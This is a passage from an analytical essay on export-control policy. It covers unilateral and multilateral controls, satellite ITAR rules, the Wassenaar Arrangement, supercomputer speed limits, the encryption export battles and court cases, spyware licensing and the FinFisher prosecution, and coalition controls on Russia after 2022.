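When one country refuses a sale and a firm elsewhere makes an equivalent product, the buyer can buy from that firm instead. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Academies report *Balancing the National Interest*, gives an example. In March 1983 an American company applied for a licence to sell a $450,000 nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, an instrument for identifying chemical compounds, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. It needed the licence only because the instrument contained microprocessors and disk drives, which manufacturers in several countries were making by the million. Officials took 910 days to approve the sale. In the meantime a German competitor sold several similar instruments to customers in the Soviet bloc.

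The United States alone controlled 27 categories of dual-use goods on national security grounds. Wrubel's larger count probably includes items that Washington controlled for other reasons. In the panel's survey of 170 American companies, which had an interest in complaining, 52% said they had lost sales in the past year mainly because of export controls, and 26% said customers in friendly countries had turned down deals for that reason. Wallerstein and Snyder write in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that the evidence for the "de-Americanization" of product lines, their term for the search for non-American parts, is largely anecdotal.

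Analytic instruments provide better evidence, because the rules for them changed twice within a year. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half the categories of instruments, and eight months later it reimposed the requirement on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's analysts estimated that exports were 7% higher than expected when the controls eased and 12% lower when they returned. The second change followed new CoCom agreements on microprocessors, so these controls were only partly unilateral.

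A consultant to the panel compared the actual system with a hypothetical one in which every CoCom member applied the same controls, and estimated that the difference cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. Lost sales to other non-communist countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc only $1.4 billion. The panel thought the assumptions were debatable and did not base its findings on the figure. The estimate also covers only costs, because the consultant did not try to work out how much technology the extra American controls had kept from the Soviets.

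Foreign governments had little reason to help enforce rules they had not adopted. Most CoCom members refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to police American re-export controls, and the panel found signs that independent foreign firms seldom obeyed them, either because they did not know the rules or because they ignored them. About 90% of re-export applications, by value, came from American companies and their foreign affiliates, though trade within such companies made up only 30 to 40% of US exports. American officers abroad, meanwhile, spent time on goods that were for sale everywhere, and one customs officer told the panel that they spent most of it "chasing after PCs."

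The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* concluded that a unilateral control on dual-use technology was justified only as a stopgap while the United States negotiated a joint one, or in rare cases of critical importance to national security. The panel said that unilateral controls reduce the allies' incentive to work out a sound joint system. It also wanted newly industrialising countries outside CoCom to control their own products, because agreements that covered only American goods would let buyers get the same products from local firms.

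### How much the buyer loses

Some illustrative arithmetic makes the argument clearer. Suppose that a country supplies a share *s* of what a buyer needs and refuses to sell any more, and that the buyer can replace a fraction *r* of what it has lost, from rival suppliers, smugglers or its own factories. The buyer's net loss is

*s* × (1 − *r*)

| Who refuses | Share withheld (*s*) | Fraction replaced (*r*) | Buyer's net loss |
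|---|---|---|---|
| One country with strong rivals | 60% | 80% | 12% |
| A coalition of the main suppliers | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| One country with a near-monopoly | 90% | 10% | 81% |

A country with strong rivals achieves little by acting alone, and its firms lose many sales. With *r* at 80%, they give up five sales for every one that the buyer goes without. The near-monopolist's firms give up only 1.1, and its controls do slightly more damage than the coalition's, without its having to persuade other countries to join. People who favour coordinated controls and people who favour acting alone can therefore accept the same formula and disagree about the size of *r*.

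They also disagree about how fast *r* grows. In the third case, the near-monopolist loses its advantage over the coalition once the buyer can replace 16% of the missing goods. If *r* starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year, that takes less than a year, and after five years the buyer's loss has fallen to 36%. A coalition's controls also erode, because the buyer can still build its own factories, but fewer experienced foreign firms are free to help. The control itself may make *r* grow faster, because a refused customer has money to spend and a rival that was too small to compete now has a guaranteed market.

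Estimates of what controls achieve can depend heavily on *r*. A 1985 study for the Pentagon estimated that approving 79 licence applications involving militarily important technology would have saved the Soviet Union between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year. The study assumed that the Soviets went without whatever the United States refused to sell them, which amounts to setting *r* at zero. The National Academies panel doubted that the estimate deserved much weight.

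The formula leaves out some of the harm a leaky control can do, because a buyer who replaces everything may still pay more and wait months for the replacements. Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they obtained illegally.

### The 1988 trade act and foreign availability

American law already required the Commerce Department to drop controls on goods that the Soviet bloc could get elsewhere, but it rarely did. In four years its analysts completed 20 assessments of foreign availability, and only three led to even a preliminary decision to lift a control. The panel blamed slow procedures and the Pentagon, which had acquired a veto that the law did not give it.

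The panel's findings created some pressure for reform, but two months after they appeared, the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale became public. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the revelation ended any serious consideration of liberalisation within the Reagan administration. Congress still limited unilateral controls in *Public Law 100-418* (1988), the trade act that also punished Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg. The act referred to "the ineffectiveness of unilateral controls" and provided that a national security control maintained by the United States alone would expire after six months. The Commerce Department could renew the control for up to six months at a time if it had found that no foreign source was available. It could also renew the control twice if the president was actively negotiating to make it multilateral. The exception for negotiations matches the panel's idea of a stopgap, but the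 other exception depended on foreign availability, whereas the panel had accepted unilateral controls in rare cases of critical importance to national security.

Congress also made the test of foreign availability stricter. The Commerce Department had to ask whether the goods were "available in fact" from abroad, in enough quantity and of comparable quality to make an American refusal pointless. It had four months to answer an exporter who said they were, and if it missed the final deadline for publishing a decision, it could no longer require a licence. The president could keep a control despite foreign availability, but then had to negotiate with the other suppliers. If the talks failed, the control would lapse after six months, or 18 at most. A product on another country's control list still counted as available if that country did not enforce the list effectively, so officials had to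 examine how governments enforced their controls as well as what they had signed.

The test requires estimating *r* for each product, which is hard. Officials could consider price, reliability, spare parts, maintenance and the scale of production, and experts could disagree about each. For example, several countries sold equipment similar to the Bryant grinding machines, but it was slower. Congress also limited the six-month rule to national security controls, so a ban imposed for foreign policy reasons, as in the pipeline dispute, would not have expired under it.

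The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, a Cold War-era paper, called for stricter controls and argued that lost sales were small beside the savings in defence spending. But it conceded that further control would serve no purpose where a truly comparable product was available and nobody could cut off the supply.

### American satellites and their rivals

US controls on commercial satellites became a standard example of what happens when one country acts alone. In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. The insurers demanded an investigation, and Loral's engineers took part without US officials present. Many in Congress believed the engineers had helped China improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's stricter rules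 for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), although the alleged violations mainly concerned the rocket.

The United States was the only space-faring country that treated all commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). It was also the only country that controlled the re-export of foreign satellites containing its parts. In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, which it said had no American parts subject to the US rules. The Space Review reported that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

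Critics of the rules often cite a fall in the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue from an average of 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives averages of 52% for 1999–2001 and 42% for 2002–06. American companies said the rules had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of their foreign sales but little more than 1% of their total sales. Officials refused fewer than 1% of licence applications, so most of the reported damage came from delay.

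Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, disputes that the rules caused the fall. Manufacturers record the revenue from a satellite when it is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites in the 1996–98 figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the same weapons rules applied. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, too late to explain a drop that had started by 1999–2001. Telecommunications companies had collapsed after the dot-com boom. Large orders from the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar had helped American manufacturers in the late 1990s, but both operators had gone bankrupt. Europe and China were building up their space industries for reasons of their own. The American share recovered to 69% by 2013, while the strict rules were still in force.

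These points are strong, but they don't show that the rules did no harm. Customers could have switched to ordinary European satellites well before Alcatel launched one without American parts, and satellites they ordered in 1999 would have shown up in the figures from about 2002. The revenue figures also include government satellites, so the recovery may partly reflect American government orders that foreign firms had little chance of winning. A narrower measure that avoids some of these problems is the US share of commercial communications satellites launched into geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator. That share fell from 72% in 1994–98 to 62% in 2002–06. A loss of ten points is more believable than one of 22, and the rules probably account for only part of it. In 2001 the head of the industry's association conceded that it was impossible to blame all the lost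 business on export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

The two departments reached a firmer conclusion about the controls' effect on security than anyone has about their effect on market share. In 2012 they told Congress that controls stricter than other countries' had no security benefit, because foreign firms sold many of the same satellites and parts. If customers stopped buying American parts, Washington would also know less about what other countries were building. The departments still wanted controls similar to those of other supplier countries, because even modest satellites could give a less experienced country basic military communications or jamming equipment. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department in 2014 but kept its ban on sales to China.

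State Department investigators found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the "ITAR-free" satellites, had always contained controlled American parts, because some US suppliers had not obtained the licences they needed. The suppliers were subject to American law and paid fines. American parts had proved harder to replace than the advertising suggested, and by 2013 the French manufacturer, then called Thales Alenia Space, had given up the ITAR-free line.

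### The case for using a chokepoint

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe when one country can do a great deal alone. Networks of finance, information and production tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because it is cheaper for everyone to use the same bank-messaging system or the same few makers of specialised equipment. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut a rival off from the whole network. Farrell and Newman call Washington "a spider at the heart of a global web" in a passage that Lind and Mastanduno quote in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

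In the formula, *r* is low at a chokepoint. The country that controls the chokepoint can lower *r* further by threatening the firms that might replace its goods. If a Korean or Taiwanese chipmaker cannot operate without American software and equipment, Washington can make it stop selling to China whether or not the chipmaker's government agrees. The foreign direct product rule is designed to do this. The pipeline ban also applied to foreign firms, but European firms could make the turbine parts themselves.

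Coordination has sometimes depended on one country's power over the others. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end economic aid to any country that would not help keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union. CoCom's early members were rebuilding after the war and needed the money. A government that starts alone may also get others to join, as the United States did with the Netherlands and Japan over chip-making machines. The National Academies panel expected instead that allies would leave the work to Washington. Whether allies join probably depends on how much they have to lose by refusing.

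Lind and Mastanduno accept that chokepoints exist but doubt that they last, because the country that holds one is tempted to use it for more and more purposes, other governments become reluctant to help, and the target finds ways round it. One of their examples is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It recovered from the first Trump administration's controls, which commentators had described as a lethal blow, by developing its own technology, including an operating system that may compete with those of Google and Apple. But a substitute may be worse or more expensive than the original, and a government may have wanted only to delay the target by several years.

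### How coalitions weaken controls

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, examines why earlier statistical studies had found that economic sanctions succeeded more often when fewer countries cooperated. Drezner concluded that the usual problem was members breaking their promises under pressure from exporters at home, rather than coalitions weakening their demands in order to agree. A target that sees members breaking their promises has good reason to wait. Coalitions backed by an international organisation held together better.

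Drezner studied sanctions meant to force a government to change its behaviour, so his finding does not fully apply to controls meant to deny a technology. Controls that keep a machine from a country for ten years have delayed its access even if they then collapse, whereas a government that waits for sanctions to collapse may concede nothing. CoCom's history still fits his account of backsliding, although CoCom did have an organisation, if a weak one.

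Agreement can also shorten the list of controlled goods. If every member has a veto, the list will contain only what the least willing member accepts. Suppose the coalition in the earlier example agrees to control only half of the items that matter. The buyer's loss then falls from 76% to 38%, which is still more than the 12% that a country with strong rivals can impose alone, but less than half of what the near-monopolist can. A short list is easier to enforce, however, because officials can give each item more attention.

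Consensus also takes time, and a buyer who sees a control coming can stockpile, whereas a government acting alone can issue a rule the same day. In a body with hostile members, consensus may never come. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and, according to Lind and Mastanduno, has obstructed updates to its control lists. Using a unilateral control as a stopgap, as the panel suggests, deals with the delay as long as an agreement eventually follows. If none does, the government must either drop the control or keep bearing its burden alone.

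### Should there be a new CoCom?

Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export control policy at the Commerce Department under President Obama, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new formal regime in *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022). They argued that the existing bodies concentrate on weapons and the items needed to make them, and require consensus among governments with conflicting interests. A smaller group of friendly countries that make the important technologies could agree more quickly and control goods for wider strategic reasons.

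A formal regime could strengthen enforcement within member countries, which bilateral deals often neglect. If each member writes the common controls into its own law, its police and prosecutors can pursue violations as crimes. Congress tried to encourage better enforcement in 1988 by offering to let American firms export without a licence to CoCom members that met certain standards, including penalties heavy enough to deter, trained officers with power to investigate, and documents that allowed officials to trace goods. A new regime could make a similar offer, which would give exporters in every member country a reason to want good enforcement.

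Lind and Mastanduno object more to optimism about coordinated controls than to the controls themselves, although they are usually counted as opponents. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, they described today's arrangement, in which Washington bargains with one country at a time, as looser than CoCom and less able to encourage cooperation. Mastanduno thought controls worth the effort if governments keep the list of controlled items short. But both doubted that the allies would sustain a regime against China. Western Europe faced a Soviet army nearby, whereas the Netherlands is far from China and sells a great deal to it. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths and other critical minerals, which the Soviet Union could not do.

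Neither position can be tested directly, because nobody has tried to build such a regime. The more convincing view is that an institution can make an existing agreement easier to enforce but cannot make governments willing to agree. CoCom's weekly meetings did not stop French firms from selling milling machines to the Soviet Union, even though its members agreed far more on containing that country than today's suppliers agree on containing China. A regime limited to a few products with few makers would require less of its members and so has a better chance of working.

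A coordinated system of controls would also have to bind the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration pressed allies to restrict their sales to China, then allowed American firms to sell Nvidia's H20 chips and chip-design software there, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals. Allied governments objected that Washington was trading away restrictions it had asked them to share, and some suspected that it did so for commercial advantage. CoCom's rules required the consent of every other member for an exception for a listed item.

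## Computers, encryption and a looser regime, 1990–2013

After the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict, and they closed the committee on 31 March 1994. Over the next two decades governments tried to control fast computers, encryption software and spyware under much looser common rules. These goods were also harder to control than the 100-tonne milling machines that Toshiba Machine had sold to Leningrad, because a buyer could link many small computers to do the work of a large one, and anyone could copy a program.

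### The Wassenaar Arrangement

In July 1996, 33 countries, including Russia, approved CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members. Its founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires each member to control everything on two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use items, under its own law. Members also report the licences they refuse to each other. For ordinary dual-use items they report totals twice a year, and for sensitive ones they report each refusal within 60 days. A government that approves a sale must also inform the others if one of them refused essentially the same sale in the previous three years.

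A Wassenaar member may still approve a sale that another member has refused. Suppose Germany refuses to let a firm sell a laser to a company in Pakistan. A French firm can sell the same laser a week later, and the French government only has to report the licence within two months. CoCom's members could block each other's exceptions, but *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that no Wassenaar member can overturn another's decision or forbid this undercutting. The members also named no common target, and the founding text states that the arrangement is not directed against any state.

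Changes to the lists and admissions of new members require consensus. Any member government can therefore still block new controls that others propose, although it can no longer block their sales.

The member list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not include China, Israel, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Some non-members copy the control lists into their own law. Cyprus is the only EU country that is not a member, but EU law requires it to control the same dual-use items.

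Russia's membership became a serious problem after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia objected to other members' proposals to control new technologies, including quantum computers and chip-making equipment. In 2025 a Russian veto again blocked several additions, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The changes that all 42 members accepted that year included clearer entries on parachutes, paragliders and lasers. Russia has also obstructed the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

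Some governments got round Russia's veto. Britain and Canada put many of the blocked items on their national lists in 2024, and the European Commission added such items to the EU list in September 2025. EU law allowed the Commission to do this only to reflect international commitments, so it argued that EU countries had accepted the controls as participants in Wassenaar, even though Russia had kept them off the official lists. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Covington, gives the arrangement's nickname as "Wassenaar minus one". The veto has thus delayed controls more than it has prevented them, but members such as India, South Africa and Turkey have no duty to adopt the additions, and buyers can exploit the differences between countries' rules.

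### Speed limits for computers

Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate explosions, aircraft and submarines. In the 1980s the United States and Japan made nearly all supercomputers, and in 1984 they agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. Supercomputers were then single large machines, made in small numbers, so officials could keep track of them.

US officials required a licence for computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated a computer's speed from its specifications rather than timing it on real work. McLoughlin and Fergusson record how the limit rose. From 1996, the table gives the limits for civilian buyers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries that Washington considered risky.

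| Date of rule or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Military buyers had a lower limit (2,000 MTOPS in 1996) until the government abolished the distinction in 2000.

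Ordinary processors drove most of these increases. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, so the White House set the limit just above them, at 28,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, the faster ones would have needed a licence for export to China.

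A buyer who could not import one fast machine could also link many slower ones. Each computer in such a cluster works on part of the problem and exchanges results with the others over a network. Twenty computers of 3,500 MTOPS each add up, on paper, to 70,000 MTOPS, and none would have needed a licence under the August 2000 limit. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that people were building clusters of about that speed from ordinary parts. A research centre in India, one of the restricted countries, had a cluster. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

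Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers because they were harder to run. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that building a cluster was easier than running it. A supercomputer's manufacturer supplied software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data around, but the owners of a home-made cluster had to do much of this by hand. The export limits probably made fast computing more laborious for foreign weapons laboratories but did not prevent it.

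### Could officials have held the line?

In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) warned that some computers could not be effectively controlled. They judged this by a computer's power, size, price, ease of upgrading and number sold, and by whether dealers resold it. They considered machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS already uncontrollable and expected the same of 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997. The government set its 1996 limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS.

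GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that control was impossible. The study had estimated that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand sales, and it had not calculated what tracking would cost. These are fair objections to the method, but the spread of fast desktop computers and clusters soon bore out the study's main conclusion.

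The controls failed because cheaper computers kept improving, which raised *r*, the fraction of the loss that a buyer could replace in the earlier formula. Rival suppliers were not the cause. GAO found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. Buyers in China and Russia could not readily get unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS from abroad. The main suppliers were acting more or less together, as the National Academies panel had recommended in 1987. Closer coordination would not have helped unless they had been willing to stop selling personal computers.

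Officials also relaxed the controls in 1996 by leaving exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. After the US government had refused to let Russia buy computers for nuclear work, the weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM machines without licences. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Russia refused to return the computers, and after two years of negotiation it moved them to a new commercial centre in the same town. In China, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha.

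Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries. It also required officials to check every such computer after delivery, although a check could confirm only the computer's location and not what it was calculating. By January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue, including some on computers that were no longer fast enough to need controls.

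Nobody had established how much harm the exports could do. The president's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers below the new limit. An Energy Department study had found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions, while a country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) argued in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that a useful control needed an important military problem that only fast computers could solve, a hostile country able to pursue it, and a machine that officials could control. They thought controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few cases met all three conditions.

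The government nevertheless kept raising the limit based on what was for sale. Its justification for the 190,000 figure again focused on the availability of computers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a better measure of a computer's speed, but it still applied to one machine at a time. The American limits on AI chips, introduced in 2022, also rely on calculated performance.

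### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States put encryption products on the same control list as weapons. The State Department issued the licences, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on them. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing powerful encryption methods. An NSA employee warned an engineers' association that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead.

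By the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption as well. The government let companies export it if the keys were short. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for mass-market software from 1992, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

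In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message that Netscape's export browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. At the end of 1996 the American government began to allow exports with 56-bit keys, provided that companies promised to develop systems through which investigators could recover the keys. Few customers wanted such systems. A 56-bit key would have taken Doligez's machines more than 1,400 years to break, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group in the United States, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

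A free program had already made the limits easy to evade. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let people encrypt email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Others uploaded it to the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. From 1993 the Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence, an offence that could bring a prison sentence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. They would have had trouble proving that Zimmermann, who had released the program inside the United States, was responsible for its export, and a conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad.

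Officials did not apply the controls to printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. When a new version came out in 1997, its makers printed the code in volumes totaling thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors, and turned the text back into a working program without breaking American law. A foreign intelligence service could have done the same, so controlling code on disk but not on paper did little to keep it from anyone willing to do some tedious work.

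### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper and instructions. The State Department told him that the source code and the instructions needed a licence, though the paper did not. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", because they required official permission before publication. President Clinton then moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the same court struck down that department's rules too.

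The government appealed, and in May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion held that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion", and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The ruling covered source code as cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, but did not give companies a right to export finished encryption products. The Department of Justice asked for a rehearing, arguing that even if the rules on source code were struck down, those on other encryption products should remain in force.

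Less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, in an order of 30 September 1999 by Chief Judge Hug (1999). Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein also challenged the new rules, unsuccessfully, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. No appeals court ruling in his favour therefore remains in force. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* treats the 1997 district court decision as the leading case, but district court decisions do not bind other courts.

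Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. A district court ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

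Both cases helped establish that source code can be speech, but neither ruled out all controls on its export. A judge could accept the whole Junger decision and still uphold a narrow rule on dangerous code.

### Why Washington gave way in 2000

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department issued rules that allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most customers, usually after a single technical review. The rules also let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. Diffie and Landau (2000) wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the computer industry saw the change as a victory after "a protracted tug of war".

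Free copying had undermined the controls years earlier, because from 1991 anyone willing to learn PGP, a slightly awkward program, could have strong encryption. Yet the government kept restricting commercial software for almost nine more years. Prosecutors could charge managers at a company like Microsoft and block its sales, but they had no such leverage over an anonymous person who posted PGP abroad.

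Foreign supply weakened the case for restricting those companies. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The count did not measure quality or sales, but a foreign bank that wanted strong encryption evidently did not need an American supplier. Washington tried to limit this foreign supply through Wassenaar, whose members agreed in December 1998 to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But six months later, Germany announced a policy of promoting strong encryption and the German firms that made it.

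Free-speech law probably explains why the government exempted published code. The exemption removed much of what the academics had complained about, and it came while the government faced a rehearing in the Bernstein case that it might lose. But a ruling for Bernstein would not have freed commercial products, so the courts cannot account for most of the relaxation.

Pressure from industry most likely determined when the White House loosened the controls. Software companies complained that customers abroad rejected their weaker export versions, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The White House announced that September that it would loosen them. Companies would have had less to complain about if foreign rivals had not been selling strong encryption, so the foreign supply and the lobbying reinforced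 each other.

### What the encryption controls achieved

The controls did weaken the encryption that most people used. Few users change a program's default settings, and for much of the decade the foreign editions of popular American browsers came with 40-bit keys. Anyone who intercepted a message encrypted with such a key could read it with a modest number of computers. An intelligence agency would have considered this a success, though how much the NSA learned from it is not public.

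The export rules also left some Americans less secure. A company that did not want to maintain two versions of a product could sell the weaker one everywhere. Websites kept accepting export-grade keys so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never switched them off. The rule that led to these keys ended in 2000, but in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick modern browsers and servers into using the keys and then break them.

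James Lewis, a critic of export controls, writes for the think tank CEPA that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, and that the Americans then came to dominate internet software and services. If he is right, the controls hurt American companies, but not permanently. The controls delayed strong encryption for the mass market by most of a decade, but hardly delayed it for people who sought it out.

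### Spyware and the FinFisher case

Spyware led governments to try again to control software, this time to protect people from the buyers. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists found that European companies had sold surveillance systems to governments in Egypt, Libya and elsewhere. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added two kinds of product to the dual-use list: equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale, and products related to "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a device's defences to extract data or change how its programs run.

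The drafters tried to avoid banning the exchange of such code altogether. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers still objected, because they find flaws by writing the same kind of code as attackers and often send it to colleagues abroad. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the control in May 2015, companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them hostile, and the department withdrew the proposal. Wassenaar members added exemptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The United States did not adopt the control until October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to it.

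The EU put the new entries into its own law at the end of 2014, but each member state still decided which sales to approve, and they reached very different decisions about which buyers were acceptable. Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a broad licence covering many countries in 2015. It revoked the licence a year later, after leaked internal emails named customers with poor human rights records. Greece licensed the sale of Predator, a program for spying on phones, to Madagascar.

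Spyware firms could also choose which government regulated them by moving to another country. They need little more than programmers and an office, so they can move far more cheaply than a maker of chips or machine tools. Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, moved much of its business from Cyprus to Greece after the Cypriot police began to investigate it in 2019. In 2023 a European Parliament committee concluded that Cyprus had sound rules on paper but was in practice an attractive base for sellers of surveillance technology. The French firm Amesys came under criminal investigation over sales to Libya, and former managers carried on the business through companies in France and Dubai.

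Germany brought the most important criminal case. The Munich company FinFisher sold FinSpy, a program that could read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. In 2017 somebody used a fake website to plant it on the phones of people on a Turkish opposition march. Researchers who analysed the program concluded that the company had made it after the EU's licensing rule took effect, and the German government said it had approved no such exports. Four campaign and media organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's offices the following year.

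FinFisher declared itself insolvent in 2022. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. According to the prosecutors, the managers signed the contract, worth about €5 million, in early 2015, routed it through a company in Bulgaria, and named the Turkish customs authority as the user. The false paperwork resembled Toshiba Machine's, and as in that case, people outside the licensing system discovered the sale. Unlike earlier investigators, those in the FinFisher case had copies of the exported product, which it had left on its victims' phones. The charges still came more than eight years after the sale, when the company no longer existed.

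## Controls on Russia since 2022: a wide coalition and rerouted trade

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other governments jointly restricted exports to Russia. It was the largest test of coordinated controls since CoCom closed. Coalition members' direct sales of the most important goods to Russia almost stopped, but Russia bought many of the same goods through countries outside the coalition.

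### Who joined and what they restricted

The Global Export Control Coalition has 39 members, according to BIS's *Exporting Commercial Goods*, guidance that the United States issued with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Taiwan and Singapore, which are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, also imposed controls on Russia. China, India, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Central Asian states did not, and neither did Hong Kong, a centre of the world's chip trade.

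President Biden said the measures would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. The United States issued two foreign direct product rules, covering Russia and Belarus, so that foreign factories using American technology needed licences too. It also worked with the EU, Britain and Japan on a common list of the goods that Russian weapons makers most needed. The list had 38 items in July 2023 and later grew to 50. The Bureau of Industry and Security identifies each item by its six-digit international customs code, so a bank or freight company can check an invoice against the list without engineering knowledge. But the codes are broad. One covers all processors and controllers, most of which go into civilian products.

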